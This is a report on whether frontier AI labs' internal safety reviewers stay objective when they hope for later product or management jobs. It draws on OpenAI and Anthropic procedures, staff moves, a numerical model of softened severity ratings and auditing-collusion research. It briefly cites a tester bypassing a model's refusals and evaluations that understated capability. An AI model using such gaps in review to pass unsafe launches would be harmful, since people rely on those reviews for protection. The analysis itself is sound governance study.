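# Independence of Internal Safety Review When Reviewers Expect Later Product or Management Roles

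## What internal safety review decides and where a career can affect it

Internal safety review is the assessment of an AI model's dangers and safeguards by the staff of the lab that develops it. At frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, reviewers test, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon and whether its safeguards withstand attacks. Their conclusions bear on whether the lab keeps training the model, whether its own staff may use it, and whether it is released.

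A reviewer is any employee who tests a model, rates its risk or advises on whether it may proceed. This includes members of the red team, who look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The reviewed team is the research or product team whose model, safeguard or launch plan the reviewer assesses. Both work for the same company, so a reviewer may later join or run a team whose launch she assessed. If she expects to, she may go easier on that team during the review. No lab appears to have published a measurement of this effect. Most of the relevant research comes from other fields, mainly internal auditing, credit rating and regulation.

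### OpenAI: from the first test to the board

Astra, which OpenAI assessed in the summer of 2026, shows what is at stake. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

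OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for releasing such a model. The second version, published in April 2025, appears to be the latest available. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. By August, the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

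OpenAI's safety review begins with tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and OpenAI sets in advance the score on each test that suggests the model may have crossed a danger threshold. Staff can add "deep dives," such as red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies or work by outside assessors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the 2023 version, assigned the technical work to a Preparedness team, which reported regularly to an advisory group.

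Staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report. If a model needs safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders. On capability, the SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. On safeguards, it can recommend deployment, request more testing, or call the safeguards insufficient and propose stricter conditions. OpenAI wants the group to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the members weigh disruption to the launch as well as the danger.

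The SAG only makes recommendations. The chief executive or their designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. This person, whom the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership", can also decide without the SAG's participation.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release over safety concerns. The members at that time were Zico Kolter, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. People with such careers have little reason to want a job on an OpenAI product team. But they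 depend on others for information. Company leadership briefs them on the evaluations, although they also meet regularly with representatives of the safety and security teams.

OpenAI Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one year, may reappoint them, and appoints the chair, a post the company expects to rotate. The executive who receives the SAG's advice therefore chooses the advisers and decides each year whether to keep them. The framework does not list the members or their regular jobs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes them as "internal safety leaders", which is narrower than "OpenAI leaders". The distinction matters because a member who also ran a product would have a direct stake in when it launched.

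The framework does not specify how long the people who run the tests serve or who manages them. Their position in the company has also changed. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams for "tighter connections across the company", and it reorganised again in 2026.

The number of reviews is growing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Two months later, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use and from there to outside customers. These determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, so the group may not see all of them. Each added review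 is another occasion when an employee may have to tell colleagues that their project must wait.

### Anthropic: two executives and a trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed more often, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some internal ones. It adds a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

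The company's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff comment on it, looking for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and how development and deployment should proceed. No standing advisory group sits between the experts and the executives.

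The executives normally make the decision before they send the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who elect part of the board. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. In April 2026, Anthropic also authorised the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of outside reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

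Anthropic discloses less than OpenAI about appointments. The governance section of its policy sets out the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties, but not who appoints the officer, for how long, or to whom the officer reports. It also omits these details for the experts who write the first draft. Anthropic does have conflict rules for outside reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company or family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. These rules are a minimum, and they don't cover reviewers who hope to be hired by Anthropic.

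### Five points of judgement

Published procedures show who is allowed to decide and where a reviewer has room to be lenient, but they are not evidence of how any reviewer has behaved.

The first decision is the scope of the tests. OpenAI's framework covers any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that an existing Safeguards Report does not address. A model derived from one already below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has jumped, and an employee has to supply that reason. The SAG rules on ambiguous cases, but someone must first notice the ambiguity and bring the case to the group.

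Reviewers also decide how much evidence is enough. A model often performs far better when testers work hard to draw out its abilities, so a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look harmless. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's abilities to be low. Nothing suggests that anyone's career prospects played a part, but the episode shows how easily a test can fall short without anyone falsifying a result.

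The severity rating has the largest consequences. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated "High". If a model is rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI uses both test scores and "holistic judgment" to set the rating. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

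A severe rating also disadvantages the reviewed team. Amelia Glaese, the OpenAI vice president who oversees safety work, told reporters that Astra's extra protections may sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. OpenAI still gave Astra the severe rating, so its review process can reach conclusions that hurt a launch. The public rating doesn't show whether each person in that process drew conclusions as strong as the evidence supported.

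Wording gives a reviewer finer control over how serious a finding appears. Suppose a tester gets past a model's refusals in nine of thirty attempts, using a method that any patient user could copy. She can report exactly that, or she can write that "determined testers occasionally bypassed the safeguard", which is hard to call false but makes the problem seem much milder to an executive. The second version is a softened finding, one that the reviewer reports as less serious, less certain or narrower than her evidence supports.

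The last decision is whether to escalate a concern past the people who would normally settle it. At both companies, any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, promises protection from retaliation, and lets staff choose among recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. But a concern about a launch may not involve a breach of policy, and then the reviewer has to decide whether escalating it is worth a dispute with people she may soon work for.

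These five points differ in how easily others can check them afterwards. An outsider with access to the test data can compare a rating or a sentence with the evidence behind it. Anthropic gives at least 200 employees the unredacted Risk Report, and some of them may know the data well enough to object. It is much harder to discover later that nobody ran a test or raised a concern. If career prospects do affect reviewers, the effect would be easiest to miss in scope, evidence and escalation.

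### Independence, objectivity and the next job

In this report, a review function is independent if the people it reviews do not control it through reporting lines, pay or appointment. Objectivity refers to an individual reviewer's unbiased judgement. A lab can have an independent review function whose reviewers are not objective.

In a hypothetical case, a lab places its red team under the general counsel, who hires the testers and sets their pay, and no product executive has any say. One tester has been talking to the head of the coding product about a job there next year. She tests that product's new software agent and finds that it sometimes sends customers' passwords to outside websites. She rates the fault "moderate", although in the spring she rated the same fault "high" in another team's product. Nobody pressured her and the red team is still independent, but her judgement was not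 objective.

A reviewer can also be fair without being independent. A tester who reports to the head of the product may rate its faults fairly, though the lab would struggle to prove this to outsiders. By the same definition, the SAG may well be independent of any one product team, but it is not independent of the executive who appoints its members and decides whether to launch.

The job the tester hopes for is an expected role, meaning a later job that a reviewer thinks is likely and that the reviewed team or its managers can influence. A reviewer who plans to leave for a university has no expected role in this sense, because the product team cannot affect whether she gets the post. A reviewer who will be moved into the product team next month but doesn't know it has no expected role either.

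Expected roles come in three kinds, and the pull on the reviewer is different in each:

- **Joining the reviewed team.** The reviewer needs the goodwill of a hiring manager and of future colleagues, all of whom will remember who held up their launch.
- **Working under the team's present manager.** This can happen without any application, for instance when a reorganisation puts the safety staff under the executive whose models they assess. The manager will then set the reviewer's pay and write her appraisals.
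- **Becoming the team's manager.** Here a more senior executive usually makes the choice, and the reviewer may want to look like someone who gets products out. She will also inherit whatever faults she lets through, which gives her a reason to be strict that the other two situations lack or have only weakly.

Reviewing one's own past work creates a different conflict from expecting a later role. An engineer who built a model's safety filter and then joins the red team may be reluctant to find that the filter fails, because the failure would be hers. She is protecting her reputation and does not need anyone's favour. The lab can also anticipate this conflict, because it can identify from its records who built the filter and give the test to somebody else. An expected role is harder to detect, since it may exist only as a remark over lunch or a hope that the reviewer has told nobody about.

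Movement of people between a body that judges others and the organisations it judges is known as a revolving door. Two common remedies are cooling-off periods and look-back reviews. A cooling-off period is a set time that must pass between reviewing a team and working for it, or the reverse. In a look-back review, someone re-examines a person's past assessments after that person takes a job with someone they assessed. OpenAI has begun to apply cooling-off periods to outsiders. In November 2026 it announced work with embedded evaluators, who are employed by an outside organisation but work inside the lab with access to its internal systems. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". The Preparedness Framework has no such provision for the company's own reviewers.

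### Internal audit as the nearest parallel

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls, accounts and operations work as its managers claim. Some companies also use the audit department to train future managers, promoting its staff into management elsewhere in the business after a few years. An auditor in such a department assesses people who may soon be her colleagues, her boss or her subordinates. A safety reviewer who expects a later product or management role is in almost the same position. Researchers have studied these auditors for years, in experiments and in company data, and no other group of reviewers is both as similar to lab staff and as well studied. Credit raters and government regulators are less similar because they judge organisations that do not employ them.

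The parallel with auditing is weakest on the standard of judgement. Accounting has settled rules, so a second auditor can check the same invoices and say whether the first was right, but model risk has no comparable rules. OpenAI describes safety cases, the structured arguments used in aviation and nuclear power to show that a system is safe, as an aspiration it is still building towards. Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for outside review of its Risk Reports. If an auditor who wants a management job slants her findings even under firm rules, a safety reviewer can do the same more easily and with less risk of being noticed. But some safety staff chose the work because they fear what these models could do, which may make them harder to sway than an auditor who always meant to move into management. Audit research can show that the incentive is worth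 worrying about, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect inside an AI lab.

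## How AI labs move safety reviewers into other roles

OpenAI moves its senior safety staff often enough that a reviewer there has reason to expect another job in the company. Between 2024 and 2026, three people in turn headed Preparedness, the team that tested OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks, and all three went on to other work at OpenAI. Most of the individual moves with a known destination led to research or company-wide posts. One led to a three-month internship on a team working on healthcare applications. There is no documented case of a reviewer becoming the manager of a team they had reviewed.

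The evidence is mostly journalism. In April 2025, Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, described the first two leadership changes at OpenAI's Preparedness team, neither of which OpenAI publicly announced. One of the former heads later discussed his career in *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), an interview for OpenAI's own forum. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that closure. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relay reports by Wired and the Financial Times on the changes of the following summer. Mint's profile *Who is David Robinson?* describes a move into safety work rather than out of it.

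Four kinds of change could affect which roles a reviewer expects to hold later. A reviewer may take another job in the company. The company may dissolve a safety team and reassign its staff, or put the team under research or product leaders. Product staff may also move into safety work.

| Date | Move at OpenAI | Type | Destination | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment team closes | Team dissolved | Both leaders leave OpenAI | Obsolete |
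| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry stops heading Preparedness | Reviewer takes another job | Research on reasoning | Obsolete |
| 2024 | David Robinson leaves policy planning | Move into safety work, though not from product | Safety Systems | Mint |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness team closes | Team dissolved | Other departments | Obsolete |
| Spring 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stops heading Preparedness | Reviewer takes another job | Internship on healthcare applications | Obsolete |
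| By July 2025 | Quiñonero Candela finishes his internship | Former reviewer takes another job | Head of recruiting | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment team closes | Team dissolved | Seven employees go to other teams; the leader becomes chief futurist | Platformer |
| July 2026 | Safety teams begin reporting to Mia Glaese | Safety placed under research leadership | Combined research and safety organisation | TNW |
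| End of July 2026 | Senior staff in existing teams take over biological and cyber risk | Team dissolved, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | Existing teams | TNW |
| Summer 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro stops heading Preparedness | Reviewer takes another job | Work on recursive self-improvement | TNW |

### Three heads of Preparedness

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in late 2023. The following July, it replaced the team's head, Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and reassigned him to research on reasoning, a model's ability to work through a problem in steps before it answers. One anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all", but that opinion doesn't explain why OpenAI moved him.

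Quiñonero Candela took over that month. He had joined OpenAI to study how people interact with AI, in a very small group within the safety organisation, and then agreed to help with Preparedness. In about March 2025 he became an intern on the healthcare team. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to write code again. For three months he worked on tests of how well OpenAI's models answer real health questions, and he simplified part of the team's code. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that he would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity".

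In his OpenAI interview, Quiñonero Candela said that as he was finishing at Preparedness, chief executive Sam Altman told him the company needed more leadership and asked whether he was interested in another, bigger role. He asked to be an intern instead. The recruiting job came up months later, over dinner with the chief people officer, and he told the audience that he "didn't see it at all".

Quiñonero Candela did not expect the recruiting post while he ran Preparedness, and he chose the internship himself. His conversation with Altman is more relevant, because the chief executive, who normally has the final say on a release, was also offering the head of Preparedness his next job. Quiñonero Candela did not name the role, and nothing in his account suggests that the offer influenced an assessment. But the offer shows that such influence could arise at the top of the company, where the same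 few people decide on launches and senior appointments.

OpenAI then left the post without a dedicated permanent holder. In December 2025, it was advertising the job at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. About five months later, he moved to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. TNW called this a narrower brief, but it may still be safety work, since the Preparedness Framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research.

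None of the three held the post for a full year. If OpenAI appoints a successor, that person could reasonably expect to move to another role at the company before long, without knowing which one.

OpenAI also rotates the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). A spokesperson told Obsolete in 2025 that the group's leaders served one-year terms to balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, was then chair and oversaw decisions about which safeguards a model needed. She left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). A chair on a one-year term knows from the start that she may move to another assignment within months, and the executives she advises are well placed to influence which one.

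### The teams OpenAI closed

Staff below the team leaders are much harder to follow. OpenAI closed Superalignment, a team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, in May 2024 after both its leaders left. The company distributed the team's work elsewhere internally, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*. When OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team that October, the team's senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, commonly means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's new chief economist would take on some of the responsibilities, but had no details on where the other staff would go.

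Platformer reported that OpenAI had transferred the seven employees of its Mission Alignment team to other teams. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which doesn't make its members reviewers who test models or advise on a launch. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and resigned about five months later, in July 2026, according to Gizmodo.

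Some people from these teams may now build products, but outsiders can't tell because public accounts include so little about where individuals went. Others have left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16 by August 2024, which he attributed to people "individually giving up".

These closures are weak evidence of motive, because OpenAI also closes teams that have nothing to do with safety. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that in November 2026 the company dismantled its robotics team, moving the researchers to chief research officer Mark Chen and the applied and hardware work to president Greg Brockman's organisation. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests". An executive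 who wanted fewer separate teams for ordinary business reasons would have made many of the same changes to the safety teams.

### Safety and research under one executive

The change with the widest reach came in July 2026, when Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia (Amelia) Glaese, who later explained Astra's safeguards to reporters. OpenAI expanded her title from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). She already had safety experience from leading alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend.

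Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, left the company. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams, became interim head and reported to Glaese. TNW counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the newsletter aidatumpoint, adds that Glaese reports to Chen. That fits with Chen having announced the change, though the newsletter is a weaker source than the news reports.

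This reorganisation created a real prospect that a whole group of reviewers would work under the manager of the team they reviewed. For example, a tester might find in June that a research team's new model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. Her department head would take the finding to the research leadership as an outsider. In August she would report through Jain to an executive with responsibilities in both testing and research. Her desk and daily work might not have changed, but an executive with a stake in research would now influence her promotion and her department's budget.

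The strength of that conflict depends on which research teams Glaese oversees, which is unclear from her title. If she has little to do with training the models under review, the reporting lines for review and training meet one level higher, at Chen. A tester several levels below might hardly notice the change, but it more directly affects Jain, who must report unwelcome findings upwards.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

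In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for areas including biology and cybersecurity. According to Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026), OpenAI had described the change as "streamlining". On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW had published its own version of the story without first asking OpenAI for comment. The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". TNW noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

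Neither account disputes that different senior people are responsible for different dangers, but they differ on whether those people still form a team. OpenAI had spread out the work before. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work, including those for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. The company nevertheless hired a new head of Preparedness the following February, and he was still in the post in mid-July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can keep a team's name while its members work in several parts of the company.

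A reviewer's independence depends partly on who her boss is. TNW's original article concluded that the decisions now rested with people inside "the teams shipping the product". If so, a biology tester might answer to a manager whose main task is the launch. OpenAI says she answers to a research leader under the head of safety, which would put her a step further from the product. OpenAI's account is more specific about reporting lines, but the company has an interest in the answer, and no organisation chart is public. Even in that account, the reporting line continues from Jain to the vice president of research and safety.

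A single team with its own head also makes it clearer who is responsible for the overall judgement. If a model is slightly below the danger threshold in both biology and cybersecurity, two separate leaders could each judge their own area acceptable, and neither would have the job of asking whether the combination was. Jain or the SAG could still ask, but OpenAI has not explained how they divide that work.

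### Research, product and management

Four former leaders of safety teams made five documented job changes inside OpenAI. Mądry and Scandinaro moved to research or something close to it. Quiñonero Candela took a recruiting post and Achiam became chief futurist, roles in neither research nor product. The only move towards a product was Quiñonero Candela's healthcare internship, where he was a beginner working under a mentor and had no authority over the team. Much of his work there still consisted of testing models.

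Mądry is the closest case to a reviewer joining a team whose work he had reviewed. Preparedness assessed OpenAI's most capable models, and the company's first reasoning model came out in late 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. But he had moved months before that release, so he may never have assessed the model. Obsolete also describes him as working on reasoning but does not say he led that work. The public record on OpenAI contains no case of a reviewer clearing a model and then taking over the team that built it, which would be the clearest example of the problem. However, that record mainly covers people senior enough for journalists to notice.

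Movement into safety work is documented even less. Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 as head of policy planning and moved in 2024 to Safety Systems, where he helped develop the system cards that OpenAI publishes about its models' safety. Mint calls him the leader of Safety Systems, but other outlets give that title to Heidecke, so Robinson probably led part of it. Someone who moves from product to safety might be loyal to old colleagues or reluctant to find fault with her own work, but Robinson's move offers no evidence on either because he came from policy.

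In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to its generative AI product group, a much more direct transfer into product work than any example from OpenAI. In December 2020, the company, then called Facebook, had dissolved its civic integrity team and spread the staff across other teams. That team dealt with election misinformation and similar harms on a social network, so it only loosely resembles a frontier lab's reviewers. Quiñonero Candela had earlier held both kinds of job at Facebook, where he founded the company-wide applied machine learning team and led the technical strategy for responsible AI.

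In 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This is the largest move from product towards safety among these examples, but security engineers do not necessarily judge whether a model may launch. Any of the transferred engineers who did assess models and expected to return to their old teams would face the same conflict as a reviewer hoping for a first product job.

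These examples show that labs do move safety staff, sometimes whole teams at once. They are too few and too uneven to show how often reviewers change jobs across the industry, and they can't show whether anyone wrote a gentler report before moving. Testing that would require the reviewers' assessments from before each move and a comparison with reviewers who stayed.

### The case for integration

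Chen defended the July merger in the memo that PYMNTS quotes. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after shorter cycles, and that this had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

Timing is the strongest part of this argument. Suppose researchers plan to train a model on a large collection of biology papers, a few of which explain how to make a virus spread more easily. A reviewer who attends the planning meetings can ask them to leave those papers out. If she first sees the model a week before launch, it already contains that knowledge. She can still recommend a filter, which a determined user may get around, or a delay that her colleagues will resent.

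Integration can also improve the tests, because a reviewer who works beside the researchers is more likely to know which tools and prompting methods bring out a model's full ability. Researchers may also be more willing to act on her findings. TNW describes the risk that a central team becomes a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", and notes that many security organisations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

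Critics of the merger, as summarised by TNW, worry that a safety team that reports inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. Suppose a tester wants two more weeks to examine a model. If safety and research have separate heads, the two executives debate the request, and the chief executive may have to hear both sides and decide. If the teams share a head, she weighs the request against a schedule she also has to meet, and the chief executive may never learn that anyone wanted more time.

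The SAG limits this problem because it can ask for more tests, but it relies on the reports it receives. If the tester lost an argument in a meeting before anyone wrote the report, the group may never learn of it.

Chen's argument and the objection are compatible. Safety staff can gain influence over how researchers build a model while losing some of their power to stop its release, and a lab needs them to have both the influence and the power. The speed that Chen cites also partly undercuts his argument, because when release cycles are shorter, a two-week delay takes up a larger share of the schedule and a reviewer needs more standing to request it.

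OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence for the new structure. In August 2026, after the merger and the disputed change to Preparedness, the company slowed work on the model and moved some of its testing into more isolated environments, so research leadership over safety evidently did not rule out restraint. But OpenAI hasn't said who made that decision, and Astra's abilities were so extreme that almost any review process should have caught them. The merger would matter more for a borderline model, where a reviewer could defend either a delay or a launch. Tom's Guide notes that outsiders don't learn how often a launch changed because someone inside objected.

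## How an expected role can change what a reviewer reports

A reviewer who hopes to join the reviewed team can soften a finding in two ways. She may know a flaw is serious but describe it as milder, because a harsh report could keep her from getting the job. Or she may come to believe the flaw is mild, because that conclusion suits her, and report her belief honestly. Economists have mostly studied deliberate slanting, using mathematical models of auditors, regulators and employees, while psychologists have studied the honest mistake in experiments. None of the work in either field comes from an AI lab.

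### A small model of a softened finding

A simple model shows how the incentives combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a lab rates flaws from 0 to 10. A reviewer believes the severity of a flaw is t and reports it as r. She chooses the report that makes her total cost as small as possible:

k(t − r)² + p·f·r + p·h·(t − r)

The first term is the penalty for inaccuracy. The weight k stands for everything that makes her care about accuracy, including her conscience, her fear of what the model could do and the chance that someone checks her work. Because the gap is squared, the penalty is small for a slight distortion and rises steeply as the distortion grows.

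The second term is the harm to her career. Here p is the chance that she gets the expected role, and f is how much each point of severity she reports will harm her if she does, for example because her new manager remembers the delay. The third term covers the part of the flaw she hides, t − r. If she inherits the team, each hidden point harms her by h, because she is now responsible for the flaw.

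Suppose she raises her report slightly. Her accuracy cost falls at the rate 2k(t − r) and the expected cost of hidden defects falls at the rate p·h, while her career cost rises at the rate p·f. At the best report these changes cancel out, so 2k(t − r) + p·h = p·f. Rearranging gives the amount by which she understates the flaw:

t − r = p(f − h) / (2k)

Let t = 7, k = 1, f = 6 and h = 2, and suppose the lab blocks any launch with a reported severity of 6.5 or more. If the reviewer has an even chance of getting the role (p = 0.5), she understates the flaw by one point, reporting 6, and the launch goes ahead. Her total cost is 21 if she reports the truth, 20 if she reports 6, and 21 if she reports 5, so she has no reason to report less than 6.

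If p, the chance of the role, is only 0.1, she reports 6.8 and the lab blocks the launch. She has still softened the finding, but not enough to change the decision. The decision changes once p passes 0.25, so a fairly modest chance of a transfer is enough to get this model approved.

| Reviewer's situation (t = 7, k = 1, f = 6) | p | h | Report | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to join the team and share some of its problems | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | Goes ahead |
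| Unlikely to join the team | 0.1 | 2 | 6.8 | Blocked |
| Likely to join, but will never answer for the flaw | 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | Goes ahead |
| Likely to become the team's manager | 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | Blocked |

The last row shows that a future manager can also overstate a flaw. If she will inherit the defect, she would rather the lab made the present manager fix it before she arrives. Overstating the flaw does no harm at a true severity of 7, because the lab should block the launch anyway. But if she believed the severity was 6.2, she would report 6.7 and delay a product that should launch.

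This overstatement depends on the assumption that every exaggerated point brings her something useful, such as more engineers for repairs. The assumption enters through the third term, which becomes a gain when r is larger than t. If the benefit stopped once she had reported the whole flaw, she would report exactly 7.

### What the model leaves out

The chance p is fixed in the model, but a real reviewer may raise it by being lenient, which would strengthen the temptation. The team in the model also resents each point of severity equally, whereas a product manager probably cares much more about whether the launch goes ahead.

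Suppose the reviewer's career suffers only if the lab blocks the launch, and that she would lose 6 units from a block if she got the role. At p = 0.5, her expected loss from a block is 3. If a flaw has severity 7, she can avoid the block by understating the severity by just over half a point. The penalty for inaccuracy and hidden defects is then about 0.75, so she understates it. If the flaw has severity 9, she would have to understate it by two and a half points, for a penalty of about 8.75, so she reports the truth. In this version, career prospects distort her reports only in borderline cases.

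The model also leaves out the executive who reads the report. If he knew that this reviewer always took off one point, he could add it back. But he would need to know p, f, h and k, and p may be only a hope that the reviewer has told no one about.

The model's largest omission is testing. It assumes the reviewer already knows how bad the flaw is, but in practice she first decides what to test and how thoroughly. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish misreporting an inspection's result from an earlier deal in which the supervised person pays the supervisor to stop inspecting. They find that an employer can ignore the earlier deal if inspection is likely to produce information cheaply. Some safety tests are cheap and automated, but expert red-teaming and laboratory studies are not, and a reviewer who skips them has no results from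 them to misreport.

### Deals between supervisors and the people they supervise

Economists usually describe deliberate leniency as collusion. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, final version 1986) models the basic case with three people. A principal owns the business, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent on the principal's behalf. The agent knows how favourable his working conditions are and wants to hide good ones so that he can take it easy and blame a poor result on bad luck. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the conditions and sometimes learns nothing. She can't forge proof, but she can hide it and claim she found nothing.

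The agent will pay the supervisor to withhold the proof, up to what it would cost him. The principal can prevent the deal only by paying her at least as much to hand it over. This makes supervision more expensive and less useful, and Tirole concludes that such coalitions may considerably reduce the supervisor's effort and communication within the organisation.

In a lab, the executive who decides on the launch is the principal, the product team is the agent and the reviewer is the supervisor. If a finding would cost the team's manager a $50,000 bonus, then in Tirole's terms the manager would pay up to $50,000 to bury it, and the lab would have to pay the reviewer at least that much to report it. The manager can hire the reviewer instead of paying her cash.

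Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, applied the idea to auditing. In their model, shareholders use audit reports to set the terms for a manager who knows more about the business than they do. Audits are imperfect, and the manager can bribe an internal auditor to collude with him. Internal auditors cost nothing extra, whereas external auditors are expensive but never collude. The shareholders may do best by sending in external auditors at random.

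They also find that punishing the manager more heavily can backfire, because a manager with more to lose offers a larger bribe, which makes collusion more costly to prevent. This matters for labs that attach heavy consequences to a severe rating. A rule that halts development protects the public if reviewers apply it honestly, but it also makes it more valuable to the reviewed team to have a reviewer who rates the AI model one step lower, which raises f in the small model.

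Kofman and Lawarree assume that external auditors are honest. An outside evaluator who hopes the lab will hire her would not fit that assumption, so their result supports random outside checks only if the outside evaluators have nothing to gain.

*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) models an employer who can't tell which auditors would accept a bribe. To stop collusion, the employer must reward all of them for refusing bribes, which wastes money on those who would have refused anyway. If the employer tolerates collusion instead, the dishonest auditors make audits a weaker deterrent. A lab has the same problem with safety staff, many of whom may not be swayed by the prospect of a product job.

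It also matters whether others can verify what a reviewer reports. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) studied a supervisor who monitors how hard an agent works. She showed that the possibility of collusion costs the employer nothing extra when the supervisor's report is "hard" information, which others can verify. A complete log of thirty attempts to break a safeguard is close to hard information, but a reviewer can choose the rating "moderate", which is not, without hiding or inventing any test result.

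The weakest point of these models as a description of lab staff is that they need two people to make a bargain. Brezis and Weiss (1997) relax the idea of a bribe, arguing that where open bribes are unsafe, a firm can capture a regulator by offering her a later job that pays more than she could earn elsewhere. Her present salary can't counter this, because she receives it whatever she decides.

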